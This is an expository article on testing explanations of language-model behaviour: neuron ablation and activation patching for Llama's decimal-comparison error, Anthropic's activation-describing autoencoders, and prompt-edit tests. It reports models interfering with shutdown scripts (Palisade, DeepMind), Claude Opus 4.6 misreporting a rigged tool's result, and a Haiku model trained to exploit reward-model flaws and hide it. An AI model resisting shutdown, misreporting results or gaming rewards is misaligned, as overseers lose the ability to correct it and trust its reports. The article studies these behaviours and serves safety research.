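Two later studies show how much matching can matter. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines circuits, small sets of components meant to reproduce a model's behaviour. An existing circuit reproduced 14% of the model's errors, and an extended version reproduced 75%. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% (median 29%), so part of the gain came from adding components of that kind. In models that process images, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compares selected attention heads with others that attend about as much from one image to another.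 These matched heads achieved about 40% of the selected heads' advantage over random heads in one of four comparisons, and did about as well as random heads in the other three.

### Other explanations of the improvement

Meng and colleagues treated the 76% figure as inconclusive evidence that Llama confuses decimals with Bible verses. They raised three other possibilities, each of which would need a different experiment to test.

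The Bible-verse neurons might be a general distraction. If so, Llama has a sound way of comparing numbers, many irrelevant neurons interfere with it, and removing any large group of them would help. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found similar interference when language models fail to close brackets correctly. Separate components make their own predictions, and faulty ones can overshadow sound ones.

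An investigator could test whether the verse neurons merely distract the model by zeroing 500 other neurons that are as active and affect the output as much, but whose descriptions concern something unrelated, such as cooking. If accuracy again rose to about 76%, verses would have no special role. Another test would compare pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, where the larger number is the earlier verse, with pairs like 9.8 and 9.85, where the larger number is also the later verse. If verse order causes the errors, zeroing the verse neurons should help only with the first kind of pair. If the neurons merely distract the model, zeroing them should reduce errors on both.

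Alternatively, the neurons may have several functions, and "Bible verses" may describe only one of them. The same neurons might respond to numbered sections of a document or to versions of a program, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. They might also take part in arithmetic. To test this, an investigator could record each neuron's activation on scripture without numbers, on version numbers and on ordinary sums. The investigator could then zero only the neurons that respond to scripture alone. An improvement after zeroing those neurons would support the Bible-verse account, while an improvement only after zeroing the others would count against it.

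It would also help to check whether the neurons linked to the Bible overlap with neurons that other researchers have tied to arithmetic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) re-examines 28 neurons in one layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained as an assistant. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on addition from about 94% to 23.6%. Because so few neurons can have such a large effect, even a small overlap could affect how the model handles numbers for reasons unrelated to the Bible.

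The third possibility is overfitting. The researchers found the suspicious concepts by looking at particular examples, so the chosen neurons might matter for those examples and similar ones but not for number comparison in general. To check this, researchers can fix the list of neurons first, then test it on comparisons that weren't used to choose it, with different numbers and wording. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* does this, measuring its extended circuit on 26,000 held-out examples. If the gain from the Bible-verse neurons shrank sharply on new comparisons, the original 76% would overstate their importance.

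The explanation spread without most of these qualifications. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture video from February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shows ChatGPT answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and repeats the explanation involving neurons associated with Bible verses. He says that he has not read the paper and that nobody fully understands the error. But Transluce's evidence concerns Llama, and his example is ChatGPT, whose neurons the public cannot inspect. The error may have a different cause in each model.

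Users also applied the method to other errors. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' open letter, a reader describes asking Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The reader used Monitor to find active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, guessed that the model was interpreting the letter as rupees (Rs), suppressed those neurons and got the correct answer. The reader reports only one question and no comparison with suppressing random neurons, so suppressing almost any neurons might have corrected the answer.

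### The same question in different formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, began with the prompt instead of the neurons. Llama correctly chose 9.8 in what he calls the Simple format, which puts "Answer:" after the question. It chose 9.11 in the Q&A format, which puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and it was also nearly always wrong with Meta's official chat template. Changing the format is a counterfactual prompt edit, and if the results are right, it affects the answer to this particular question.

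Sandoval first suspected that formatting tokens drew attention away from the numbers. These tokens did account for more of the attention output in layer 10 when the model failed (75.6%) than when it succeeded (59.4%). But when he set the share to various values between 40% and 60%, the error remained. He concluded that the difference was correlated with the error but did not cause it.

He then tried activation patching, copying activations from a run in the Simple format into a run in the Q&A format. When he copied everything in a layer, the model produced gibberish. He reports that when he copied only the attention part of layer 10, the model gave the correct answer in all 1,000 runs. Copying the attention part of a neighbouring layer did not fix the error. In the reverse test, copying layer 10's attention from the Q&A run into the Simple run made the model answer incorrectly every time.

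Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31, and Sandoval also tried copying only some of them. He reports that copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads repaired the answer, but copying seven or fewer never did, nor did copying any set of odd-numbered heads. He concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and odd-numbered heads serve other functions.

If all these results are correct, the difference between the two runs in layer 10's attention is enough to switch the answer in either direction. This would not show that the heads compare numbers, because the copied activations might carry the answer "9.8" itself, or only the information that the prompt is in the Simple format, with later layers making the comparison.

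Copying from a Simple-format run about different numbers would help to separate these readings, for example from a run that asks about 3.2 and 3.7 into one that asks about 9.8 and 9.11. If the model then answers 3.7, the heads carry an answer, but if it answers 9.8, they more likely carry something about the format. The order of the numbers matters too. Sandoval reports a successful repair only for "9.8 or 9.11", where the larger number comes first, so a patch that made Llama name whichever number came first would also look like a perfect repair.

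### How far the repair can be trusted

The 1,000 successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. Running the same prompt 1,000 times then repeats one calculation instead of producing 1,000 independent observations. His 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore does not measure how often the repair would work on other questions. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with this setup. The chat template has an error rate of 95% in one place and 100% in another, although identical runs should give either 0% or 100%. A table of other models lists rates such as 5%, 25% and 85% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

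The account of the heads contradicts itself. The abstract says that eight even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, but the introduction says that it needs all 32 heads and that no subset has even partial success. One figure shows a 100% success rate for each even-numbered head on its own, but a table shows 0% for single heads. Sandoval also says that he tested every combination of even-numbered heads and every combination of odd-numbered heads, 50 times each. That would be about 6.6 million runs, but he reports only four to five hours of computing time for the whole study.

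There is also a reason to doubt the pattern before looking at any data. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads has almost no significance. Swapping two neighbouring heads, together with their weights, would leave the network's computation unchanged. It is hard to see why training would give even-numbered heads one function and odd-numbered heads another. The code that selects or copies the heads could also produce an alternating pattern, and a replication would have to rule that out.

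It is unclear what Sandoval copied. In some passages he describes copying the attention output (what the heads add to the residual stream), and in others the attention pattern (the weights they give to each position). Copying the output brings in information from the successful run, while copying the pattern changes only how the heads weight positions in the failing one. He also copied position by position, but "Q:" at the start of one prompt shifts every later word, so the same position holds different words in the two runs. The appendix also labels the Q&A prompt, which fails every time elsewhere in the paper, as the Simple prompt, which always succeeds.

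In a separate experiment, Sandoval ablated eight neurons that were more active in the chat format. He describes a random control for this experiment but gives no results for the control. In the experiment on heads, the odd-numbered heads serve as a control of the same size in the same layer. This design is sensible, but its value depends on the doubtful reports about which heads worked.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the even-numbered-heads result. The nearest evidence comes from *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which tested an earlier model, Llama-3-8B, on arithmetic. The model got 75.4% of multiplications right when they were written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words. Copying the activations of certain neurons from successful runs into failed ones substantially improved accuracy. These results support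 the broader idea that format affects how well a model handles numbers and that activations from a better run can help, but they are not evidence about layer 10 or even-numbered heads.

Sandoval's university described the work much more confidently. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* claims a "60% accuracy improvement" with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace before the repair worked. He does not report how the patched model performs on other tasks.

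### Can both explanations be right?

Both accounts could be true, because they concern different parts of the process. Transluce proposes what the model confuses the numbers with, and Sandoval proposes which prompts trigger the error and where in the model a change can prevent it. The Q&A format might lead the heads in layer 10 to pass on information that makes Bible-verse neurons in later layers more active, and those neurons might then make the model more likely to answer 9.11.

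Anyone with the model could test this combined explanation. If it is right, Sandoval's patch should make the Bible-verse neurons less active or reduce their effect on the output. Zeroing those neurons should also help much more in the Q&A format than in the Simple format, where the model already answers correctly. If the patch worked without changing those neurons, the two interventions would alter the same answer in separate ways.

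Sandoval used Monitor only for other tests. He compared ten neurons that fire on "9.11" and found mostly small differences between the Simple format and the chat template. He also tried steering eight neurons towards their values in the successful run, but this never corrected the error. He chose those eight because they differed between formats, not because they responded to scripture, so the failure is not evidence against Transluce's result with 500 neurons.

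His five pairs of numbers are a bigger problem for the Bible-verse explanation. In every pair, the smaller number would be the later verse, so a model that followed verse order would get all five wrong.

| Numbers | Later as a verse | Answer in the Q&A format | Did the patch repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.11 | Wrong | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.12 | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.85 | Right | No error to repair |
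| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.25 | Right | No error to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.11 | Wrong | No |

The model was right on three of them. Five pairs are few, and the study's other problems make any single row uncertain, but the table suggests that verse order is at most part of the cause. The table also weakens Sandoval's claim that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears. He gives a figure of 80% of the pairs, but the error appeared in two pairs and the repair worked in one.

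A third explanation has the same difficulty. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to the way a model splits numbers into tokens. The model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and may then compare 11 with 9. That comparison would also put 8.12 above 8.7. The splitting also undermines one of Sandoval's measurements. He treats a rising probability of the token "9" as a sign that the model is settling on 9.8, but 9.11 begins with the same token.

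All three explanations do not establish whether the model fails to make the correct comparison or makes it but doesn't use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied a related task in which several small models compared numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe identified the larger number from the models' activations with over 90% accuracy, while the models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time. If the same is true of 9.8 and 9.11, a repair could work by removing interference or by strengthening a comparison the model already makes, so several explanations would fit the same improvement in accuracy.

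The 76% result is the stronger of the two because it covers many comparisons and has a random control. It supports the claim that the selected neurons contribute to Llama's errors on those comparisons, but it does not establish that they do so by representing Bible verses. Sandoval's patch at layer 10, if it works as he reports, changes the answer to one question. But the attention at that layer differs between formats because something earlier in the network differs, and the patch leaves that earlier difference in place.

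## Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian and misreported a tool's result

Transluce and Sandoval both studied Llama after it was trained, and neither explained how training led to its mistake. A company investigating its own model can also search the training data. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model it released in February 2026. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned.

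Anthropic first described both investigations in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues discussed the two cases again in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and explained how they had trained a tool to describe the model's activations in English.

### Turning an activation into words and back

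A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, the vector in the residual stream at a single token and layer, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. If h is the activation, z the verbaliser's text and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training tries to minimise

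L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries, and E is the average over many activations and the texts the verbaliser might write about them. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

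The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression because there is a right answer for every text. The verbaliser has no correct description to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement. It generates descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely.

The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a preparatory stage, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. In the preparatory stage, Claude Opus 4.5 summarised passages of text, and the researchers trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage. They had asked Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. The finished verbaliser kept the style of these summaries, so the thought-like wording of its descriptions is not evidence that they report thoughts.

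Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two models had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer details such as a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

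### "Russian" before "vodka"

In the published example of language switching, a distressed user writes at 3 a.m., entirely in English, that they are drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. The most obvious possible cause is the word "vodka".

The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. Anthropic reports that the description at "next", seven words earlier, included "the text opens with Russian", and the one at "sitting" mentioned broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A transformer's activation at one word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so "vodka" cannot have produced either description.

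A second tool, a sparse autoencoder, gave a similar result. It breaks an activation down into a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. A feature for Russia also became active at "next". This makes it unlikely that the verbaliser's reference to Russian was made up, but both tools only show what is in the activations.

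The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian. So "vodka" was not necessary for the switch. The researchers do not report how many answers they sampled with each word, though, so we can't rule out that "vodka" made the switch more likely.

They next examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. In every conversation, the descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, and almost never named other foreign languages. If the verbaliser had been naming languages at random, the right one would not have stood out.

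However, all five conversations ended in a switch. The researchers don't report the same count for conversations in which the model answered in English, so the comparison does not show how often a foreign language appears in the descriptions when no switch follows. Johnson and colleagues' groups of images had the same gap.

The early activations might also be a by-product of whatever caused the switch. To test this, the researchers could have suppressed the Russia feature from "next" onwards and checked whether the reply came out in English. Neither account reports such a test.

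### From the descriptions to the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty data from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies, because the foreign language appeared so early and persistently. Someone might have translated the prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect slight traces of translation, because they help it predict the language of the reply. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

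This is better evidence than fitting an explanation to existing data, because the hypothesis described a specific and rather odd kind of mistake that the search could have failed to find. But a very large dataset may contain many kinds of mistake, including some with little effect on the model. The researchers do not report how many faulty pairs they found or whether the pairs covered all five languages. If none of the replies were in Korean, for example, the switch to Korean would need a further explanation.

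The direct test would be to correct the pairs, repeat the training and see whether the switching stopped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report that Anthropic did either, and the system card's account of language switching does not mention the faulty data. Both accounts describe the problem in early versions of the model. Even if it had disappeared by the release, that would not establish its cause, because training changed much else about the model in the meantime.

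Anthropic could come close to the direct test with a smaller experiment. It could briefly fine-tune two copies of an early version of the model, one on the faulty pairs and one on the same pairs with the replies translated into English. This would resemble the experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed the disease rates in their training data. Anthropic could also try new prompts, half written by native English speakers and half translated from Russian. A model that had learned to detect translation should switch to Russian more often on the translated half, whereas one that had only memorised the training prompts should switch on neither half.

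Anthropic linked another failure more closely to training data. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer and then repeatedly wrote another, which Anthropic called "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem it calculated an area of 24, wrote 48, corrected itself and wrote 48 again. The answer key used in training wrongly gave 48, so the model had received a higher reward for the wrong answer.

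The faulty item here concerns the same problem and the same wrong number, whereas the faulty translations explain only a general tendency. A description of the model's activations at one point in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". Anthropic also traced the model's answer to a "say 48" feature that was active before any calculation. The company says it often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but it doesn't give the rate for problems with correct labels, which a proper comparison would need.

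Researchers can test whether descriptions lead investigators to the right cause by planting a cause themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted cause. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could use the autoencoder traced the odd behaviour to this cause even without access to the training data. When agents could search the part of the data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

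### When the tool returned 492

In the second investigation, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 misreported the tool's output, telling the user that the result was 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

Anthropic first found that features related to bugs and deception were active, so it investigated whether the model had misreported the result on purpose. It settled on the explanation that the model had worked out 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and later copied that answer instead of the tool's.

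The main evidence for this is an attribution graph, a diagram of features connected by estimates of how much each one contributes to the next. Researchers start from a word in the output and use gradients to estimate which features raised its probability. They then repeat the calculation for those features, working back towards the prompt. In this case, the graph contained two competing paths to the place where the model gave its answer. One started from an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's output, and the other, which was stronger, started from an "ends in 91" feature active on the user's question.

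The descriptions suggested the same explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the autoencoder as the source of the hypothesis and the graph as later support for it. In the system card, the graph revealed the explanation first, and the descriptions were used afterwards, for the words that followed the false report. If the system card is right about the order, the graph was the source of the hypothesis and can't also count as an independent test of it.

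Attribution only estimates effects, so activation patching would test the explanation more directly than the graph does. An investigator could take the activations on the question from a run where the correct answer is 375 and copy them into this run. If the model then reported 375 even though the tool still returned 492, the reported number would have come from the earlier calculation.

A simpler test, which needs only new prompts, is to give the model sums too hard for it to do without the tool. It would then have no answer of its own to copy, so it should report whatever the tool returned. If it still changed the tool's results, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

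The descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness where the model gave the false report, but not on the words leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not been preparing to deceive. Anthropic also had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This suggests that the model could recognise the report as doubtful once it had written it.

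The omission from the earlier descriptions is weak evidence, though, because the tool can miss things. In a separate test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but descriptions of the activations right next to those words did not mention the suspicion. What the tool picks up also depends on the layer. For the model with the planted cause, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model picked up references to reward models, while others trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

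The attribution graph is therefore the better argument against a plan to deceive, because it shows an ordinary origin for the number. But it explains only why the model wrote 491. The model could have copied its own answer and still added that the tool had returned something else, and neither account establishes why Opus 4.6 left that out. The system prompt may have contributed, because it included a statement that users could not see the tool's output, though it also included an instruction to report results accurately. The researchers could have tested this by removing the statement about hidden output and counting how often the model disclosed the conflict.

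### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Another, of a rhyme about a carrot, quoted an introductory sentence that did not exist.

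The researchers used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract factual claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in descriptions of several nearby words were also more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to what recurs, and checking claims against the original text. They treat the result as a hypothesis to test by other methods.

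"Russian" does well by these standards because it is a general theme that recurred over many words. But those recurrences don't independently confirm it, because activations at neighbouring words often resemble each other, and a verbaliser that misreads one may misread the next in the same way. The researchers could also check only claims about the text, not whether the model was "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer", as one description put it just after the model reported 491.

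Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that reconstruction error is only weakly useful for catching false claims, even though a wrong description should make the activation harder to rebuild. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were noisy.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without describing it faithfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports supporting measurements. Replacing a description with one for a different activation increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between vectors, by 23.86 degrees. Changing one claim in the right description to a fluent falsehood increased it by 0.06 degrees. Training that rewards reconstruction therefore barely penalises the verbaliser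 for a single false claim.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models. As training continued, the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do, but they also contained more unsupported details. In Anthropic's models, the rate stayed steady. The two studies used different models and measures, so neither result necessarily holds for every autoencoder.

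Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding statements that a language model could verify against the text. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so they used it only in a short final phase. The reward cannot directly correct claims about what the model is thinking, because those claims can't be checked against the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a related task, predicting whether a change to the prompt will change a model's behaviour, and found that the descriptions added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

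### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by intervening. Researchers can edit the text, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and steer the model with the difference. If Δ is that difference, they replace the activation h at a chosen word with

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, for instance, the added vector is half as long as h.

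Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this with a rhyming couplet. The first line ends in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. It might also have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it.

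The next experiment avoids that problem. A user asks for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward for even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without this line, but almost always gave an even one with it. The model never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did.

The researchers edited the descriptions at the closing bracket of the code, replacing "reward" with "penalty" so that they referred to a penalty for even numbers. They averaged the vectors from five edited descriptions, added the average at that one position and sampled an answer, repeating the whole procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Because the edit changed only that word, the researchers conclude that the description had captured a belief about the situation that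 affects which number the model chooses.

Steering showed that the activation at the bracket affects the answer, which reading the activation alone could not have shown. The comparison with a random vector also makes it unlikely that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. But the model gives odd numbers by default, so the steering may have only weakened the information about the reward, without replacing it with anything like a belief in a penalty.

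Asking the model for any number, even or odd, would help distinguish between these explanations. If the steering only removes the reward, the model should give the same mix of odd and even numbers as it does without the line of code. If the steering adds a penalty for even numbers, the model should give more odd numbers than it does without that line.

A stricter control would edit an unrelated word in the same description and steer with the resulting vector. *VERS* (2026) used edited descriptions to change how often a model expresses doubt while reasoning, and found that strong steering suppressed doubt even with control edits. The researchers therefore tested single edits at low strength, where they could still tell whether the effect depended on the edit's meaning.

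The result with odd and even numbers is also fragile. The model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt and with the size of the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the experiment does not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. They do not report a similar edit for the language-switching case. Changing "Russian" to "English" in the early descriptions would have tested whether those activations influenced the reply's language.

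## Rewriting the prompt to test an explanation: shutdown resistance and everyday errors

Anthropic tested one explanation of Opus 4.6's switch to Russian by replacing "vodka" with "champagne" and rerunning the prompt. Two groups of researchers used the same kind of test to study why some models interfere with their own shutdown, and drew different conclusions.

### Interrupting a model before it finishes

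In experiments published in July 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. In 79 of 100 runs, o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, interfered with the shutdown script so it could finish the problems.

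Those runs contained no instruction about shutdown. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still interfered with shutdown in some runs. The experiments eventually covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

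Some commenters objected that Palisade had given the models conflicting instructions, because a model that accepts the shutdown can't finish its task. Palisade therefore wrote four prompts with clearer priorities and tested each in 200 runs per model. The most forceful one said that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer prompts made interference with the shutdown less common, but OpenAI's models still interfered often. Codex-mini, a programming model, did so in 47% of runs with a prompt that told it to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

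Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that unclear priorities explained the behaviour and built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Palisade had counted only successful interference as resistance, so the two groups' figures are not directly comparable. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Gemini complied immediately |
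|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The DeepMind researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. In the runs where it had advance notice and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The clearer prompt also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive, and that this test provided little evidence about self-preservation.

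A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, reproduced both results with o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

Seeing no interference doesn't rule out a low rate of it. If a model interferes with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so seeing none is compatible with rates of up to about 0.3% after 1,000 runs, 0.6% after 500 and 3% after 100. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that more runs might produce some resistance.

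### Why a prompt that stops a behaviour may not reveal the motive

The two groups largely agree about the motive. In an online reply, a Palisade researcher wrote that Palisade had never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and that models seem to resist mainly to complete their task. The researcher added that DeepMind's instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar result for a model controlling a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

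People disagree more about what the clearer prompt explains. A driver who is late for work may stop speeding on seeing a police car, but the driver was speeding because they were late, not because there were no police. Similarly, a firm instruction can outweigh a motive without removing it. One commenter on DeepMind's findings argued that a model could recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. Such a model would behave just as Gemini did.

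Several explanations predict the same results in DeepMind's two most informative tests:

| Possible explanation | Prompt puts shutdown first | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know which instruction has priority | Complies | Complies |
| It knows, but puts the task first unless the order is very firm | Complies | Complies |
| It thinks the warning is part of a puzzle | Complies | Complies |
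| It has a mild preference for staying on | Complies | Probably complies |
| It has a strong preference for staying on | Resists | Resists |

The tests are therefore evidence against these models strongly preferring to stay on, but they can't distinguish between the other four explanations. The DeepMind researchers say a mild preference remains possible.

To separate the first two explanations, an investigator could ask the model, before the warning appears, which instruction has priority. If confusion is the cause, resistance should occur mostly in runs where the model answers incorrectly. In related work, Palisade asked models to repeat their instructions and describe what they had done. Some correctly repeated the instruction to allow shutdown, then reported doing the opposite. Those models hadn't simply missed the instruction, but they may still have been unsure whether it took priority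 over the task.

Models' own explanations can also be wrong. Some said they had ignored the instruction because it came from the user, whose instructions rank below the developer's. Palisade tested this by moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put theirs. If the stated reason were correct, the models should have interfered with shutdown less often after the change, but they did so more often.

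Palisade also tested for a survival motive by warning models that they would never run again after a shutdown. Every model it tested resisted more when given this warning. Palisade is cautious about the result because the warning is unrealistic and the models may have treated the situation as fiction. The warning also makes shutdown seem more harmful in general. An investigator could compare it with a warning that the shutdown would destroy the only copy of somebody's novel. If that increased resistance just as much, the models might be trying to avoid any serious loss, not only their own.

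A rewritten prompt can fit several explanations at once. In a comment on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a reader describes rewriting Palisade's prompt as a marking scheme, modelled on training in which a program grades the model's answers. The model earns points for the task until the shutdown warning, and after that only for allowing the shutdown. The reader tried many versions on o4-mini and codex-mini, and so advises caution about the results for those two models. The prompt also makes the priorities clear, so even if it works on other models, its success would support DeepMind's explanation as much as the reader's.

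DeepMind's own prompt put shutdown first and also told the model to keep asking for problems. The second change was made because Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, and those runs had counted as failures. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from clearer directions on how to comply. Testing each change separately would show how much each contributed.

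### Renaming two parameters

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that tests explanations by changing prompts. The system first collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single answer shows the behaviour.

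That question stays fixed, so nobody can redefine the behaviour after seeing the results. An AI agent proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting a fresh set of answers each time (30 per set for the evaluation data). Another model applies the fixed question to every answer, and a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In the main example from *Would this change your answer?*, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained the function randomNum(max, min), which generates a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers,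 often after working through each step correctly.

The agent suspected the parameter names, because "max" suggests the largest possible result. When it renamed max and min to a and b and left the rest of the script alone, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong. The difference is 86.7% − 3.3%, or 83.3 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.867 × 0.133/30 + 0.033 × 0.967/30) = 0.070

or 7 points. This formula is unreliable for small samples with rates close to 0% or 100%. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to them, gives a 95% interval of about 62 to 92 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the improvement.

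Gemma ran at temperature 1, so its answers could vary, unlike Sandoval's 1,000 repetitions of a single calculation. But all the answers concern one script, so the interval does not measure how Gemma would do on other code.

The agent also tried other edits:

| Version of the prompt | Approximate share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| Original names, without the rest of the script | 93% |
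| Original names, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Upper and lower | 57% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |
| Range and offset | 20% |
| A and min | 17% |
| Multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Max and offset | 7% |
| A and b | 3% |

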